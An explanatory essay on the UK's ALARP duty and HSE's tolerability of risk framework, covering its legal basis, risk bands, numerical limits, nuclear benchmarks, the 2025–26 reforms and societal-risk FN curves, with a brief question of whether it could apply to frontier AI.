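# ALARP and the UK Tolerability of Risk Framework, and Whether They Could Govern Frontier AI

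## The legal duty and the origins of the framework

"As low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP) is the safety standard that British law sets for people and organisations whose work puts others in danger. Chemical plants, railways and nuclear power stations bring benefits that people want, but no amount of spending can make them perfectly safe, so somebody has to decide when such an activity is safe enough to go ahead. British regulators approach that decision using a policy called the tolerability of risk framework, which classes risks as intolerable, tolerable or broadly acceptable. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's general workplace safety regulator, devised the framework for nuclear power stations in 1988 and later extended it to all industries. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), which began as a division of HSE, applies it to nuclear sites today.

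The founding document, HSE's *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1988), starts from the premise that zero risk is impossible, since even a person who stays at home might die in a house fire. Someone stepping off a pavement weighs the danger and convenience for themselves, but industrial risks fall on people who have not chosen them. When a government permits a dam, the people living close by carry the risk while people further away share the benefit. Other projects shift risk from the present generation to a later one. HSE concluded that society can settle such questions only as it settles other large redistributions of benefits and burdens, through public debate, representative institutions and legal process.

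### Hazard, risk and duty-holder

HSE's *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001), which extended the framework beyond the nuclear industry, distinguishes "hazard" from "risk", although everyday speech treats them as the same. A hazard is the potential for harm inherent in a thing or situation. A risk is the chance that the hazard will harm someone, or something people value, in a specified way. For example, a store of flammable liquid is a hazard, and the risk depends on how much liquid there is, how the owner keeps it and who is nearby. HSE prefers to treat the storage, rather than the liquid's chemistry, as the hazard because the owner can then see what to change: hold less of the liquid, switch to a safer substance or build a better tank.

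A risk therefore has both a likelihood and a severity, and HSE need not weigh them equally. Where the consequences are especially serious, or the likelihood is very uncertain, HSE may look at the consequences alone, which in effect means regulating the hazard. Some critics objected that the governing statute refers to "risks" and never to "hazards". HSE could point to a 1993 case against the trustees of the Science Museum, in which the Court of Appeal had already held that "risks" in the statute conveys a possibility of danger, so a prosecutor need not show that anyone was in actual danger. To keep the duty manageable, HSE expects firms to consider only reasonably foreseeable causes of harm. A foreseeable but unlikely event, such as an earthquake, may still count if its consequences would be bad enough.

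The duty-holder is the person or organisation that the law makes responsible for controlling a risk. This is usually an employer, though designers, manufacturers, importers, suppliers and people in charge of premises have duties too. The principle is that whoever creates a risk through work must protect others from it. HSE admitted in 2001 that this was becoming harder to apply. Companies were outsourcing work, and the railways had split into separate track and train businesses, so it was no longer always obvious who was best placed to act.

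### The general duties of the 1974 Act

The present law grew out of a review, chaired by Lord Robens, that the government commissioned in the early 1970s with support from all parties. His committee concluded that continually adding regulations, and inspectors to enforce them, could not ensure safety at work. It wanted the people who create risks, and those who work with them, to carry the main responsibility. Statute would set out broad duties, and regulations would add detail where a particular danger required it.

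Parliament put this scheme into the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974. Section 2 requires every employer to ensure the health, safety and welfare at work of its employees "so far as is reasonably practicable". Under the section, this duty includes providing safe plant and systems of work, taking care in handling and transporting substances, and giving adequate training and supervision.

Section 3 requires an employer to run its business so that people it does not employ, but who may be affected, are not exposed to risks to their health or safety, again so far as is reasonably practicable. The section lists no industries or technologies, and it protects people even if they have no contract or other dealings with the firm. It is broad enough that HSE has come under pressure to police golf courses, riding establishments and pop concerts, where few people work but many could come to harm.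 In practice, HSE often leaves the public's safety to another authority whose legislation already covers the danger.

The qualifying phrase in both sections, which lawyers shorten to SFAIRP, sets the same duty as ALARP. Without it, the Act would require absolute safety, which nobody can guarantee. The phrase also lets duty-holders take cost into account, but they may refuse a precaution only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk. HSE adopted this reading from the courts, and it goes back to *Edwards v National Coal Board* in 1949.

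Lawyers and regulators call a duty of this kind goal-setting. It specifies a result and leaves the duty-holder to find the means, so it can cover dangers that nobody foresaw when drafting it, unlike a prescriptive rule, which specifies the precaution, such as a guard on a particular machine. The drawback is that duty-holders can be unsure what they must do to comply. HSE reported that small firms increasingly wanted a return to prescriptive rules, while large firms, which did not face the same problems, resisted it. British law mixes the two approaches. Some regulations impose absolute duties, and some activities need a licence. Where an accident could have severe consequences, the trend has been to require a safety case as well, a document in which the duty-holder sets out the hazards of the activity and the measures that control them.

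### From Sizewell B to all industries

The duty to do what is reasonably practicable guides an employer in judging the next precaution, but the public cannot tell from it how much risk will remain afterwards, or whether some level of risk should rule the activity out. Sir Frank Layfield addressed this gap in his 1986 report on the public inquiry he conducted into Sizewell B, a proposed nuclear power station. He recommended that HSE "formulate and publish guidelines on the tolerable levels of individual and social risk" from such stations. He believed that public opinion should underlie the evaluation of risk, and that the public had too little information to understand how nuclear safety was regulated.

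This was a new attitude. Until then, HSE recalled, people had tended to regard the extent of industrial risks as a matter for experts. Many of them thought the figures too uncertain and too difficult for the public to understand, and some said openly that discussing them only provoked objections. HSE sided with Layfield and published its account in February 1988, invited comments, and released all of them that November. Michael Barnes QC then examined the document closely at the inquiry into another proposed station, at Hinkley Point, and largely accepted it as clear and accurate. HSE issued a revised version in 1992 that took account of the comments and both inquiries.

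HSE built the framework on tests that it thought people already apply in daily life. Some risks are so great, or their possible outcome so bad, that society should refuse them altogether. Others are so small that no further precaution is necessary. For anything in between, the operator must have reduced the risk to the lowest practicable level, bearing in mind the benefits of accepting it and the cost of reducing it further. Regulators already handled asbestos, lead and radioactive materials in a similar way. They set an exposure limit for all employers, then required each employer to get as far below it as was reasonably practicable. Employers could consider cost only in the second step. For the more serious risks, an employer had to meet the basic standard even if doing so would put it out of business.

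By 1992 regulators were increasingly using the same approach for other major industrial risks. HSE proposed in 1999 to extend it to everything within the scope of the 1974 Act, received more than 150 responses, most of them favourable, and published the final version in 2001. By this time it had a more theoretical defence to offer. HSE argued that the framework combined three ways of judging risk, each of which fails when a regulator relies on it alone:

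- An equity-based rule gives every individual the same maximum level of risk. Regulators who apply it often end up planning for unrealistic worst cases.
- A utility-based rule compares the cost of each precaution with its benefit. It puts no ceiling on the risk that one person may have to bear.
- A technology-based rule demands state-of-the-art controls whatever the circumstances. Furniture makers would have to keep their workshops as clean as factories that make medicines.

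The equity rule governs the framework's top band, while decisions in the two bands below it rest mainly on weighing cost against benefit. Technological standards supplement both approaches in all three bands.

HSE considered what safeguards a nuclear power station should have, and left Parliament to weigh the benefits of nuclear power against its risks. An inspector therefore applies the framework after politicians have decided to allow the activity.

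### What "tolerable" means

HSE chose the word "tolerability" deliberately. It defined the term as "a willingness to live with a risk" for its benefits, provided people can trust that somebody is controlling it properly. An acceptable risk, by contrast, is one people will take more or less as it is. People who tolerate a risk do not regard it as negligible, and they keep it under review and expect the duty-holder to reduce it further when that becomes possible.

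The permission is therefore conditional and can lapse. New knowledge may show that a risk is larger than previously thought, or a new technique may make a further reduction practicable. Public expectations also change, and HSE noted that a society may tolerate risks in wartime that it would refuse in peacetime.

The 2001 document also specifies that the willingness in question is that of society as a whole. Individuals may well object to a risk that regulators class as tolerable. This is the least firmly grounded part of the definition, because nobody measures society's willingness directly. HSE wrote in its nuclear document that final judgements belong to the people who have to bear the risks, and not to experts alone. But HSE itself drew the lines between the bands, relying on consultation, negotiation with interested parties and its own long experience.

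### Law, policy and the current reviews

Employers have a legal duty to reduce risks ALARP, but the framework's tolerability bands are not legally binding. *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (Fingleton, 2025) traces the duty to the 1974 Act and describes the framework as HSE and ONR policy. A court trying an employer under section 2 or section 3 has to decide what was reasonably practicable, whichever band the risk falls into. HSE presented its 2001 document as an explanation of how it makes decisions. It offered figures only for risks of death and called them guidelines to be used with common sense. Separate regulations set the numerical limits that are legally binding, such as those on radiation doses.

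The practical effects of the distinction are most visible in the lowest band. Inspectors will not usually press a firm whose risks are broadly acceptable to do more, but the firm still has a statutory duty to take any further precaution that is reasonably practicable. The nuclear document called the top band "intolerable" and the 2001 document calls it "unacceptable", but the two terms mean the same thing.

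Both the policy and the wording of the duty are now under pressure. In 2025 the Prime Minister set up the Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce, led by the economist John Fingleton, to propose reforms to civil and defence nuclear regulation. Its final report that November argued that regulators and companies had turned ALARP into a demand for ever-lower risk at disproportionate cost. The government replied the following March with *Building our nuclear nation* (2026), which promised a statutory definition of "grossly disproportionate" and an expert panel on how the nuclear sector applies the bands.

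Fingleton held that ministers should define what is tolerable for the nuclear sector, because the definition is a judgement about how society values the benefits and risks of nuclear activity. He argued that regulators had filled a gap left by government. The argument is persuasive given how HSE arrived at its lines, but ministers accepted it only in part. They asked the panel to define the terms, kept the option of further action if its work fell short, and excluded the framework itself from review. The panel was due to report by June 2026. At the end of September, *Government 'slow walking' on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul* (Wangmo, 2026) reported that the Centre for British Progress had assessed some of the promised clarifications, including those on risk definitions, as more than 90 days behind schedule.

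HSE is reviewing the ALARP guidelines it wrote for its inspectors in 2001 and moving the framework onto new web pages. It says it does not intend to change the principles.

The framework might be useful well outside the industries that produced it, including for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. Some researchers and industry figures allege that these models could cause deaths on a catastrophic scale. Governments and developers have not agreed on a numerical limit for that risk, and developers largely work to thresholds they choose themselves. HSE (2026) recorded in the minutes of a January board meeting that duty-holders must already manage the risks of using AI in their workplaces. It is less clear whether a similar duty could constrain the companies that build the models. The phrase "reasonably practicable" contains no number, but regulators have come to rely on numbers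 when they apply it to the gravest risks.

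## The three bands and the yearly risk figures that divide them

HSE draws the framework as a triangle with three zones, with risk rising from bottom to top. An activity's position depends partly on individual risk, the yearly chance that it will kill one defined person. It also depends on what HSE calls societal concerns, the wider public repercussions of a hazard. A railway disaster, for example, can cause an outcry even though each passenger runs little risk. Most workplace hazards are familiar and seem well controlled, so they raise few societal concerns, and HSE can usually place them by individual risk alone.

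### What each band permits

HSE treats a risk in the top band as unacceptable whatever the benefits. The operator has to stop the activity or change it until the risk falls into a lower band, unless there are exceptional reasons to keep the activity. Outright bans are rare. Regulations in 1967 prohibited 2-naphthylamine, a potent carcinogen that vaporises easily, because workers' exposure to it was so hard to control. Public concern led to another ban, which kept people under 18 out of certain jobs in lead smelting and battery manufacture. HSE also allows for short periods in the top band, such as when emergency crews are saving lives.

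An activity in the middle band may go ahead if the operator assesses the risks using the best scientific evidence, or the best scientific advice where evidence is lacking, and chooses controls accordingly. The remaining risk must be ALARP, and the operator must review it periodically. How much the regulator demands depends on where in the band the risk falls. When the risk is just below the upper line, as HSE explained in its nuclear document, an employer must make a considerable effort even for a marginal reduction. Near the lower line, it may not be worth spending anything to reduce the risk.

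HSE regards risks in the lowest band as insignificant and adequately controlled, and its inspectors usually leave them alone once they are satisfied that the operator will achieve such low levels in practice. The legal duty still applies because Parliament set no level of risk at which it ends, and a cheap precaution can be reasonably practicable even when the risk is already tiny.

HSE was slow to make this clear. In the nuclear document, it described spending below the line as something employers "might decide" to do. By 2001 it was saying that inspectors would bear the continuing duty in mind. ONR's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2014), which nuclear inspectors use to judge safety cases, states the duty most bluntly. If a higher standard of safety is reasonably practicable, the duty-holder must by law provide it and cannot choose to stop at the line.

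### Where the figures came from

For risks of death, HSE in 2001 gave these figures for the boundaries:

| Boundary | Workers | Members of the public |
|---|---|---|
| Between intolerable and tolerable | 1 in 1,000 a year | 1 in 10,000 a year |
| Between tolerable and broadly acceptable | 1 in a million a year | 1 in a million a year |

The upper figure for workers came from the nuclear document, where HSE based it on the risks that workers already faced. HSE found that a risk of around 1 in 1,000 a year was the most that any substantial group of workers in Britain ordinarily accepted. Only fishermen and some small groups, such as divers, helicopter pilots and demolition workers, faced more. Someone who bore a risk of 1 in 1,000 every year for forty years would have about a 4 per cent chance of being killed by the job.

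HSE thought the limit for a member of the public living near a large plant should be at least ten times lower. The result, 1 in 10,000, happened to equal the average yearly risk of dying in a traffic accident. After the Hinkley Point inquiry, Barnes had proposed 1 in 100,000 instead. HSE read this as a condition for that station and kept its own limit for industry in general, but adopted Barnes's figure as a benchmark for new nuclear power stations because they could broadly achieve it. Barnes had also suggested that the average risk to workers at a plant should not exceed 1 in 5,000. HSE preferred to leave that as a check for managers, since an average depends heavily on whether the operator counts contractors and staff who never work with radiation.

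HSE set the lower boundary at one in a million a year, looking for a risk that does not worry people or change how they behave. This was about the risk of being electrocuted at home and about a hundredth of the risk of dying on the roads. American regulators had already used one in a million in the 1970s, but for cancer risk over a whole lifetime. To illustrate the figure, HSE noted that a pound of sugar contains roughly a million grains. In 2001 it also compared the figure with the total risk of dying from any cause, which it put at about 1 in 100 a year averaged over a lifetime. An extra one in a million raises that total by one part in ten thousand.

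HSE acknowledged that the upper limits "rarely bite". In 1999/2000 work killed about 1 in 13,000 people employed in agriculture, forestry and related trades, 1 in 21,000 in construction and 1 in 390,000 in services. Even in the most dangerous of these sectors, the average risk was less than a tenth of the limit. HSE had derived the limits from the activities that are hardest to control, and they reflected international agreements. In most industries, the upper limit therefore rules out very little, and the duty to reduce risks ALARP is what requires further precautions.

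### The hypothetical person

Averages like these can hide the people most at risk. HSE noted that the national average risk of dying while hang-gliding is uninformative, because most people never hang-glide. In the late 1990s, domestic gas killed about 1 in 1.5 million people a year, which would put it in the lowest band. But some landlords were skipping simple safety checks to save money, and their tenants, who were often young, faced a higher risk than average. HSE took enforcement action despite the low average.

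Assessors therefore usually calculate the risk to a hypothetical person with a fixed relation to the hazard. This may be the person most exposed to it, or someone who lives in a certain place or follows a certain pattern of life. For a chemical that does harm over many years, HSE might assume a healthy worker who spends exactly forty hours a week near it. An assessment normally needs several hypothetical people, one for each exposed group.

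For a nuclear site, HSE gave three examples:

- a child who is always in the nearest house, to represent radiation coming directly from the plant
- someone who regularly eats as much as is plausible of the local food most affected by the plant's discharges
- someone who stands at the worst spot throughout an accidental release, in the worst weather

ONR's *Risk-informed regulatory decision-making* (2024) describes a similar person, who might live on the site boundary or have the lifestyle that leads to the highest exposure.

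Using a hypothetical person with a fixed period of exposure saves assessors from studying every exposed person separately and lets them judge a plant before anybody has been exposed. It also stops employers from lowering the assessed risk to each worker by regularly replacing staff while leaving the hazard unchanged. HSE still expects a check that real people fit the assumed profile, and it may require stricter precautions if they do not.

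### Guidelines, and how engineers misuse them

HSE treats its figures as guidelines partly because most decisions do not need them. Regulations, codes of practice and official guidance usually settle what is tolerable for a particular hazard without using a probability. Societal concerns can also override the figures, as they did with gas.

HSE uses different figures for different decisions. It generally advises planning authorities against new housing near a chemical plant if the individual risk would exceed 10 in a million a year, which is ten times stricter than the general limit for the public. HSE's reason is that refusing permission for unbuilt houses costs relatively little, whereas making an existing site safer can cost a great deal.

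Risk estimates are also too rough to support a sharp line. In 2014, ONR told its inspectors not to get drawn into arguments about refining a calculation until it just meets a target. It observed that a small revision to an estimate does not make an unsafe situation safe, and said inspectors should take a pessimistic view of results that only just pass.

HSE says it would not expect the average duty-holder to look at the 2001 document, but industry uses its figures widely. Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues, in *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied*, criticise this practice from the standpoint of engineers who assess risks for a living. One common error is to compare the risk from a single hazard or site with a limit meant for all the risks a person faces at work. Suppose a plant operator faces twenty possible accidents, each with a 1 in 2,000 chance of killing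 them in a given year. Each accident passes when compared separately with the limit of 1 in 1,000, but the operator's total risk is about 1 in 100, ten times the limit.

The same mistake at the lower boundary would let a firm divide a significant risk into pieces small enough to look negligible. HSE's wording leaves some room for confusion, because the nuclear document set the public limit for any one large plant. A family living between two plants could face a risk that is within the limit from each plant but above it in total.

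Averaging over time causes a similar problem, because a plant might be very dangerous for a week and still have an unremarkable yearly figure. ONR's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026), a consultation draft, tells inspectors that a period of heightened risk should not be justified solely by its short duration, or solely by averaging the risk over a longer period.

### Converting radiation dose into risk

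Nuclear operators cannot observe a one-in-a-million risk of death, so they need a way to convert between that risk and the radiation people receive in normal operation, which they can measure. Effective dose measures the energy that radiation deposits in the body, adjusted for the type of radiation and the sensitivity of different organs. Its unit is the sievert, though everyday doses are usually given in millisieverts (mSv), or thousandths of a sievert.

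HSE put the risk of fatal cancer at 5 in 100,000 for each millisievert, which is the same as 5 per cent per sievert. Multiplying a yearly dose by this factor gives the risk that the year's exposure adds:

- 0.02 mSv × 0.00005 per mSv = 0.000001, or 1 in a million
- 1 mSv × 0.00005 per mSv = 0.00005, or 1 in 20,000
- 20 mSv × 0.00005 per mSv = 0.001, or 1 in 1,000

The legal limit for people who work with radiation is 20 mSv a year, so at this rate a worker who receives the full legal dose is at the upper boundary for workers. The legal limit for the public is 1 mSv, which carries half the risk at the upper boundary for the public. ONR has used a slightly lower rate for workers. It put the risk from 20 mSv at 8 in 10,000, which implies 4 per cent per sievert.

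The arithmetic is simple because it assumes that any dose can cause harm and that harm is proportional to dose. The evidence for these assumptions comes largely from much higher doses, such as those received by the survivors of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. HSE admitted that there was little or no direct evidence of harm at low doses, but it thought the assumptions reasonable. The result for 0.02 mSv is therefore an extrapolation, not an observed death rate.

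To compare the result with the risk of an industrial accident, HSE made a further simplification. An accident kills at once, but a cancer caused by radiation usually appears decades later, so HSE spread the eventual risk over the years of exposure.

### Basic Safety Levels and Basic Safety Objectives

ONR turned the framework into pairs of benchmarks for nuclear sites. It expects every new facility to meet the upper benchmark in each pair, called the Basic Safety Level (BSL), and the facility must then reduce risk further if that is reasonably practicable. Some BSLs are also legal dose limits, and an operator that exceeds one must take measures to get back within it.

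An older plant may fail to meet one of the other BSLs because its designers worked to earlier standards or because it has deteriorated. ONR can let it keep operating only if the operator shows that nothing more is reasonably practicable in the short term. Inspectors should also ask for a plan to reduce the risk as quickly as reasonably practicable, and consider whether to shut the plant down.

The lower benchmark is the Basic Safety Objective (BSO), which marks the start of the broadly acceptable band. Once a safety case shows that a facility meets it, inspectors need not seek improvements, only check that the argument is sound. ONR's reason is that it can use its own resources better on larger risks elsewhere.

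To set the BSLs, ONR had to divide HSE's limits between normal operation and accidents, a step engineers often neglect. HSE's upper limit for a worker is 1 in 1,000 a year, or 10 in 10,000. Radiation from normal operation can account for 8 in 10,000, which leaves 2 in 10,000 for accidents. ONR set the accident BSL at 1 in 10,000 to allow for uncertainty.

For the public, however, the risk from a dose of 1 mSv in normal operation and the full permitted accident risk add up to 1.5 in 10,000, which is 50% above HSE's limit. ONR accepted this because it thought it very unlikely that one site would reach both levels. It did not split the lower figures between normal operation and accidents, because smaller figures would have gone beyond what it considered reasonably practicable.

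### The dispute over the lower figures

The 2014 BSO for a member of the public in normal operation was 0.02 mSv a year, the dose that corresponds to a yearly risk of one in a million. HSE's nuclear document put the average dose from natural radiation in Britain at about 2 mSv a year, a hundred times as much. In parts of Cornwall, radon gas alone gave people between 10 and 20 mSv a year in their homes. A passenger receives about 0.02 mSv in five hours on a jet.

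The Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce complained that figures so far below background had become targets the industry felt obliged to meet. In Innovation News Network's *Reforming nuclear regulation* (2026), ONR said the taskforce's central finding was that regulation had become more process-heavy than the risks warranted, with longer and more complex safety cases.

Defenders of the figures reply that a BSO only marks the point at which inspectors should stop asking for more. The 2014 principles support them. ONR acknowledged that its objective for accidents to workers was demanding, and said that an operator could be justified in stopping short of a BSO if going further was not reasonably practicable.

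But the chapter containing these benchmarks was called "Numerical targets", and a reader could reasonably think that an "objective" was something to achieve. Companies also had a practical reason to aim for it, because inspectors would ask for less once they met it. EDF Energy's *Review of PSA results*, part of the safety report for a proposed reactor, cites HSE guidance that meeting the BSOs can be an important element in showing that risks are ALARP. (PSA is probabilistic safety analysis, which estimates how often combinations of faults would lead to an accident.) The taskforce's account of how companies behave is therefore believable, even though the written policy never required them to behave that way.

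The comparison with background radiation is weaker than it looks. By the standard conversion, 2 mSv a year carries a risk of 1 in 10,000, which is the upper limit for the public. If background set the standard, a nuclear site could double everyone's natural dose and still count as tolerable. The framework covers risks that an operator adds, often for other people's benefit, and HSE observed that people want such risks to be far smaller than those they accept for themselves. The comparison does show that 0.02 mSv is a very small dose, so an expensive measure to reduce it further would be hard to justify, but it has no bearing on a measure that costs almost nothing.

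### ONR's 2026 draft and the expert panel

In July 2026 ONR proposed to change both the names and some of the numbers. ONR (2026) explained in its consultation document that "risk indicators" would replace numerical targets and that the BSO would become the Regulatory Focus Level (RFL). The new name is meant to show that the figure guides inspectors' attention and is not a target for duty-holders, who can choose their own measures of risk. The main changes, alongside the 2014 upper benchmarks, are these:

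| Yearly measure | Basic Safety Level, 2014 | Basic Safety Objective, 2014 | Regulatory Focus Level, 2026 draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal dose to an employee on site who does not work with radiation | 2 mSv | 0.1 mSv | 0.5 mSv |
| Normal dose to a person off site | 1 mSv (legal limit) | 0.02 mSv | 0.1 mSv |
| Individual risk of death from accidents | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in a million | 1 in a million |

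ONR said it chose the off-site figure after considering likely doses around existing and modern sites and how accurately operators can measure them. With a risk factor of 5 per cent per sievert, 0.1 mSv a year implies a risk of 5 in a million, five times HSE's figure for the lower boundary. The on-site figure of 0.5 mSv implies about 25 in a million, or 20 in a million with the lower factor ONR has used for workers.

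These numbers are hard to reconcile with the rest of the draft. ONR repeats HSE's boundary of one in a million and defines the RFL as the boundary between the tolerable and broadly acceptable bands. It keeps one in a million for accidents, but its new figure for normal doses off site is 5 in a million. In 2014, the BSO for employees who work with radiation was already above HSE's boundary, at 1 mSv a year, equivalent to a risk of 40 or 50 in a million. The draft extends this mismatch to people off site, though 5 in a million is still only a twentieth of the upper limit for the public.

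A change in the instructions to inspectors may matter as much as the numbers. In the 2014 version, inspectors "need not" seek improvements below the lower benchmark, while in the draft they "should not". The draft's passage on RFLs also omits the earlier reminder that a duty-holder may not stop there. The duty remains because the 1974 Act has not changed, but ONR would be telling inspectors not to press for more once they find the estimate of risk credible.

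Some in the industry want regulators elsewhere to move in the same direction. On 26 November 2026 the World Nuclear Association, a trade body, called on governments and regulators to take a simpler approach to very low radiation doses, in proportion to the risk.

ONR may have to revise the figures again. When it opened the consultation on 27 July, the findings of the government's expert panel were overdue, and ONR intended to update its framework once it had them. ONR's *Nuclear industry and public invited to shape new regulatory principles* (2026) gave December 2026 as the expected date for the final principles. At the start of that month, they had not yet been published, and it was unclear whether the panel had reported.

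Ministers excluded HSE's general framework from the panel's review, so any change will apply only to the nuclear sector. If ONR adopts its draft, a nuclear inspector could stop asking questions about normal off-site doses once the risk from them is down to 5 in a million a year, while HSE's guideline for a chemical works would still be one in a million.

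## Accidents that could kill many people at once

Individual risk measures how likely one person is to die, but not how many people would die together. Suppose a chemical plant has a 1 in 200,000 chance each year of releasing enough gas to kill everyone in a town of 5,000. Each resident's yearly risk is 5 in a million, a twentieth of HSE's upper limit for the public. A different plant that killed one resident about every forty years would expose each of them to the same risk. The expected number of deaths is also the same, but only the first plant could kill the whole town at once. Regulators therefore look separately at societal risk, the chance of accidents that harm many people at once.

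### Reading an FN curve

The usual tool is the frequency-number (FN) curve, which plots the yearly frequency (F) of accidents that kill N or more people against N. To draw one, analysts list the accidents that could happen at a site and estimate the frequency and death toll of each. For every value of N, they then add up the frequencies of all accidents at least that large. Take an invented site with three possible accidents:

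| Accident | Deaths | Yearly frequency | Frequency of accidents at least this large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fire | 1 | 1 in 100 | about 1 in 90 |
| Explosion | 10 | 1 in 1,000 | about 1 in 900 |
| Gas release | 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |

The curve plots the last column. To find how often an accident at the site might kill 50 or more people, a reader finds 50 on the horizontal axis and reads the frequency from the curve above it. Only the gas release is that large, so the frequency is 1 in 10,000 a year. The curve never rises from left to right, because every accident that kills at least 100 people also kills at least 10.

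Analysts calculate the expected deaths per year, called the potential loss of life, by multiplying each accident's frequency by its death toll and adding the results. In the example, each accident contributes 0.01, for a total of 0.03 deaths a year. This single figure is convenient, but it doesn't show how the deaths are distributed between small and large accidents.

Both axes usually have logarithmic scales, on which each equal step multiplies the value by ten. A plot from the Hong Kong Environmental Protection Department for a waste treatment plant covers 1 to 10,000 deaths, and frequencies from 1 in 100 a year down to 1 in a billion. It is divided into unacceptable, ALARP and acceptable regions, like HSE's three bands. The department drew one curve with proposed developments and one without. The developments would raise the potential loss of life from 6.4 to 8.5 deaths per million years.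 Societal risk depends on how many people are within reach of an accident, so it can increase even if the plant and the risk to each existing neighbour stay the same.

### Canvey Island and the 50-death criterion

In 2001 HSE proposed one numerical criterion for societal risk. Under this criterion, the risk of an accident that kills 50 or more people is intolerable if its estimated frequency is more than 1 in 5,000 a year. A plant that operated at this limit for fifty years would have about a 1 per cent chance of such an accident.

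The criterion covers a "single major industrial activity" whose risk is assessed as a whole, such as all the chemical units one company controls at one location, a cross-country pipeline, or a railway line carrying dangerous goods. HSE particularly had in mind cases where there is some choice about accepting the hazard, such as whether a chemical works should keep operating next to a housing estate.

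The figure came from studies of Canvey Island on the Thames, where a large population lived around several industrial installations. Parliament discussed the reports, and ministers judged that the risk, after improvements, was just tolerable. HSE treated that judgement as evidence of what society would tolerate. An advisory committee on dangerous substances later endorsed the limit for the transport of hazardous goods.

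This is a narrow base for a national criterion. Ministers were deciding about existing plants that would have been expensive to close, so they may have tolerated more risk than they would at a new site. Their decision also covered only one group of installations and one kind of harm. HSE warned that its criteria apply directly only to major industrial installations and may not be valid for a burst dam or a crush in a sports stadium. It said some of these criteria were already under review, and it defended FN curves only as a helpful tool "in the absence of much else".

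HSE was also cautious about enforcing the limit. In *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, its now-withdrawn guide for inspectors of major chemical sites, HSE called the top region for societal risk "uncomfortably high" and reserved "intolerable" for individual risk. Its policy at the time was not to enforce reductions in purely societal risks. Operators were to take cheaper measures voluntarily, and larger improvements could wait until old plant needed replacing. When HSE estimated societal risk around Britain's roughly 1,400 major hazard installations, about 50 appeared to exceed the criterion.

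### How much rarer should a larger accident be?

The 50-death criterion is a single point on an FN plot. To judge an accident that could kill 500 people, a regulator needs a line through that point, and so has to choose its slope. On logarithmic axes, a slope of minus one means that an accident ten times as deadly must be ten times as rare. With a slope of minus two, it must be a hundred times as rare. For a line through HSE's point, the general formula is:

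F(N) = (1/5,000) × (50/N)^a

Here *a* is 1 for a slope of minus one and 2 for a slope of minus two. The formula gives these limits:

| Deaths in one accident | Slope of minus one | Slope of minus two |
|---|---|---|
| 50 or more | 1 in 5,000 a year | 1 in 5,000 a year |
| 500 or more | 1 in 50,000 | 1 in 500,000 |
| 5,000 or more | 1 in 500,000 | 1 in 50 million |
| 1 million or more | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 2 trillion |

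The plant that threatens a town of 5,000 would fail on both lines. Its accident has a frequency of 1 in 200,000 a year, which is two and a half times the limit even on the gentler line, with a slope of minus one. The gap between individual and societal risk widens as the exposed population grows. If an accident that would kill everyone in a city of a million has a frequency of 1 in a million a year, each resident's risk is at HSE's broadly acceptable boundary, but the accident's frequency is a hundred times the limit on the gentler line.

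A slope of minus one is often described as neutral to accident size, because the limit multiplied by the number of deaths is constant, at 0.01 on HSE's line. Accidents that kill between 10 and 100 people can therefore contribute about as many expected deaths as those that kill between 100 and 1,000, roughly 0.023 a year each. A steeper line gives large accidents extra weight, which specialists call scale aversion.

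Supporters of scale aversion can argue that a disaster does harm that a death count doesn't include, such as overwhelming hospitals or destroying a community and leaving too few survivors to rebuild it. HSE accepted in 2001 that some consequences may be too extreme to risk, however unlikely they are. Critics can object that each victim's death is equally bad whether or not others die at the same time. If a regulator makes firms spend more to prevent one accident with 100 deaths than to prevent 100 accidents with one death each, the same money may save fewer people.

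HSE moved towards the second view. Its inspectors had used a rapid screening tool that calculated both a "risk integral" and the potential loss of life. After research questioned explicit mathematical scale aversion, which gives extra weight to accidents that kill many people, HSE told inspectors to rely on the potential loss of life. This seems reasonable for the accidents a chemical works can cause, since estimating the additional harm is better than raising the number of deaths to an arbitrary power. The case for extra weight is stronger when an accident could destroy a society's ability to recover, because the harm then grows faster than the number of deaths.

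For the screening tool, HSE assumed a line with a slope of minus one through its 50-death point, and set the lower boundary of the tolerable region at about a hundredth of the upper one. It gave the upper boundary as a potential loss of life of 75,000, without a unit. The number makes sense as deaths per million years, or 0.075 deaths a year, because the line produces that total when accidents of up to 1,000 deaths are included. HSE therefore probably considered only accidents up to that size.

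HSE has not endorsed extending the criterion to thousands or millions of deaths. In 2001 it referred readers to a discussion of ways to extrapolate to other numbers of casualties, but adopted no line of its own. The figure of 1 in 100 million a year for a million deaths is an arithmetic extrapolation from a judgement about Canvey Island.

### ONR's benchmark for 100 or more deaths

The consultation draft of ONR's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities (2026 edition)* gives a separate benchmark for the total risk from all accidents at a nuclear site that would cause 100 or more deaths. The Basic Safety Level is 1 in 100,000 a year and the Regulatory Focus Level is 1 in 10 million a year. ONR did not list this benchmark among its revised values, so the numbers are the same as before.

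A line with a slope of minus one through HSE's point would put the limit for 100 deaths at 1 in 10,000 a year, so ONR's upper benchmark is ten times stricter. The difference is larger in practice because ONR counts eventual deaths as well as immediate ones, on and off the site. A release could give small doses to people hundreds of kilometres away, and some of them might die of cancer decades later. HSE said in 1992 that the limits for nuclear risk need not apply to every industry, since some hazards are arguably easier to accept.

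ONR explained in 2024 that it uses the 100-death benchmark to represent the wider consequences of a major nuclear accident, including evacuation, contaminated land and food bans. It treats the benchmark as equivalent to two measures common in other countries, the frequency of large releases and the frequency of large releases that happen too early for an evacuation. The equivalence is rough, because an accident could force a town to evacuate for years without killing 100 people through radiation.

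The draft also contains a requirement that does not depend on counting deaths. ONR expects operators to show that they have "practically eliminated" any sequence of events that could lead to a large or early release. They can show that the sequence is physically impossible, or show with a high degree of confidence that safety measures make it extremely unlikely. For the second option, the operator must show both a low calculated frequency and suitable measures at successive stages of an accident, from preventing faults to limiting the damage. These measures give some protection against errors in the calculation, which matter most for rare accidents because there is little experience to check it against.

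### Societal risk and societal concern

Societal risk is one part of the societal concerns that, alongside individual risk, help to place a hazard in its band. HSE also counts among them the loss of trust in the firm, the regulator and the government after something goes wrong. It found that such concerns tend to arise when:

- an accident could kill many people at once
- people find it hard to judge the danger for themselves
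- children or other vulnerable groups are exposed
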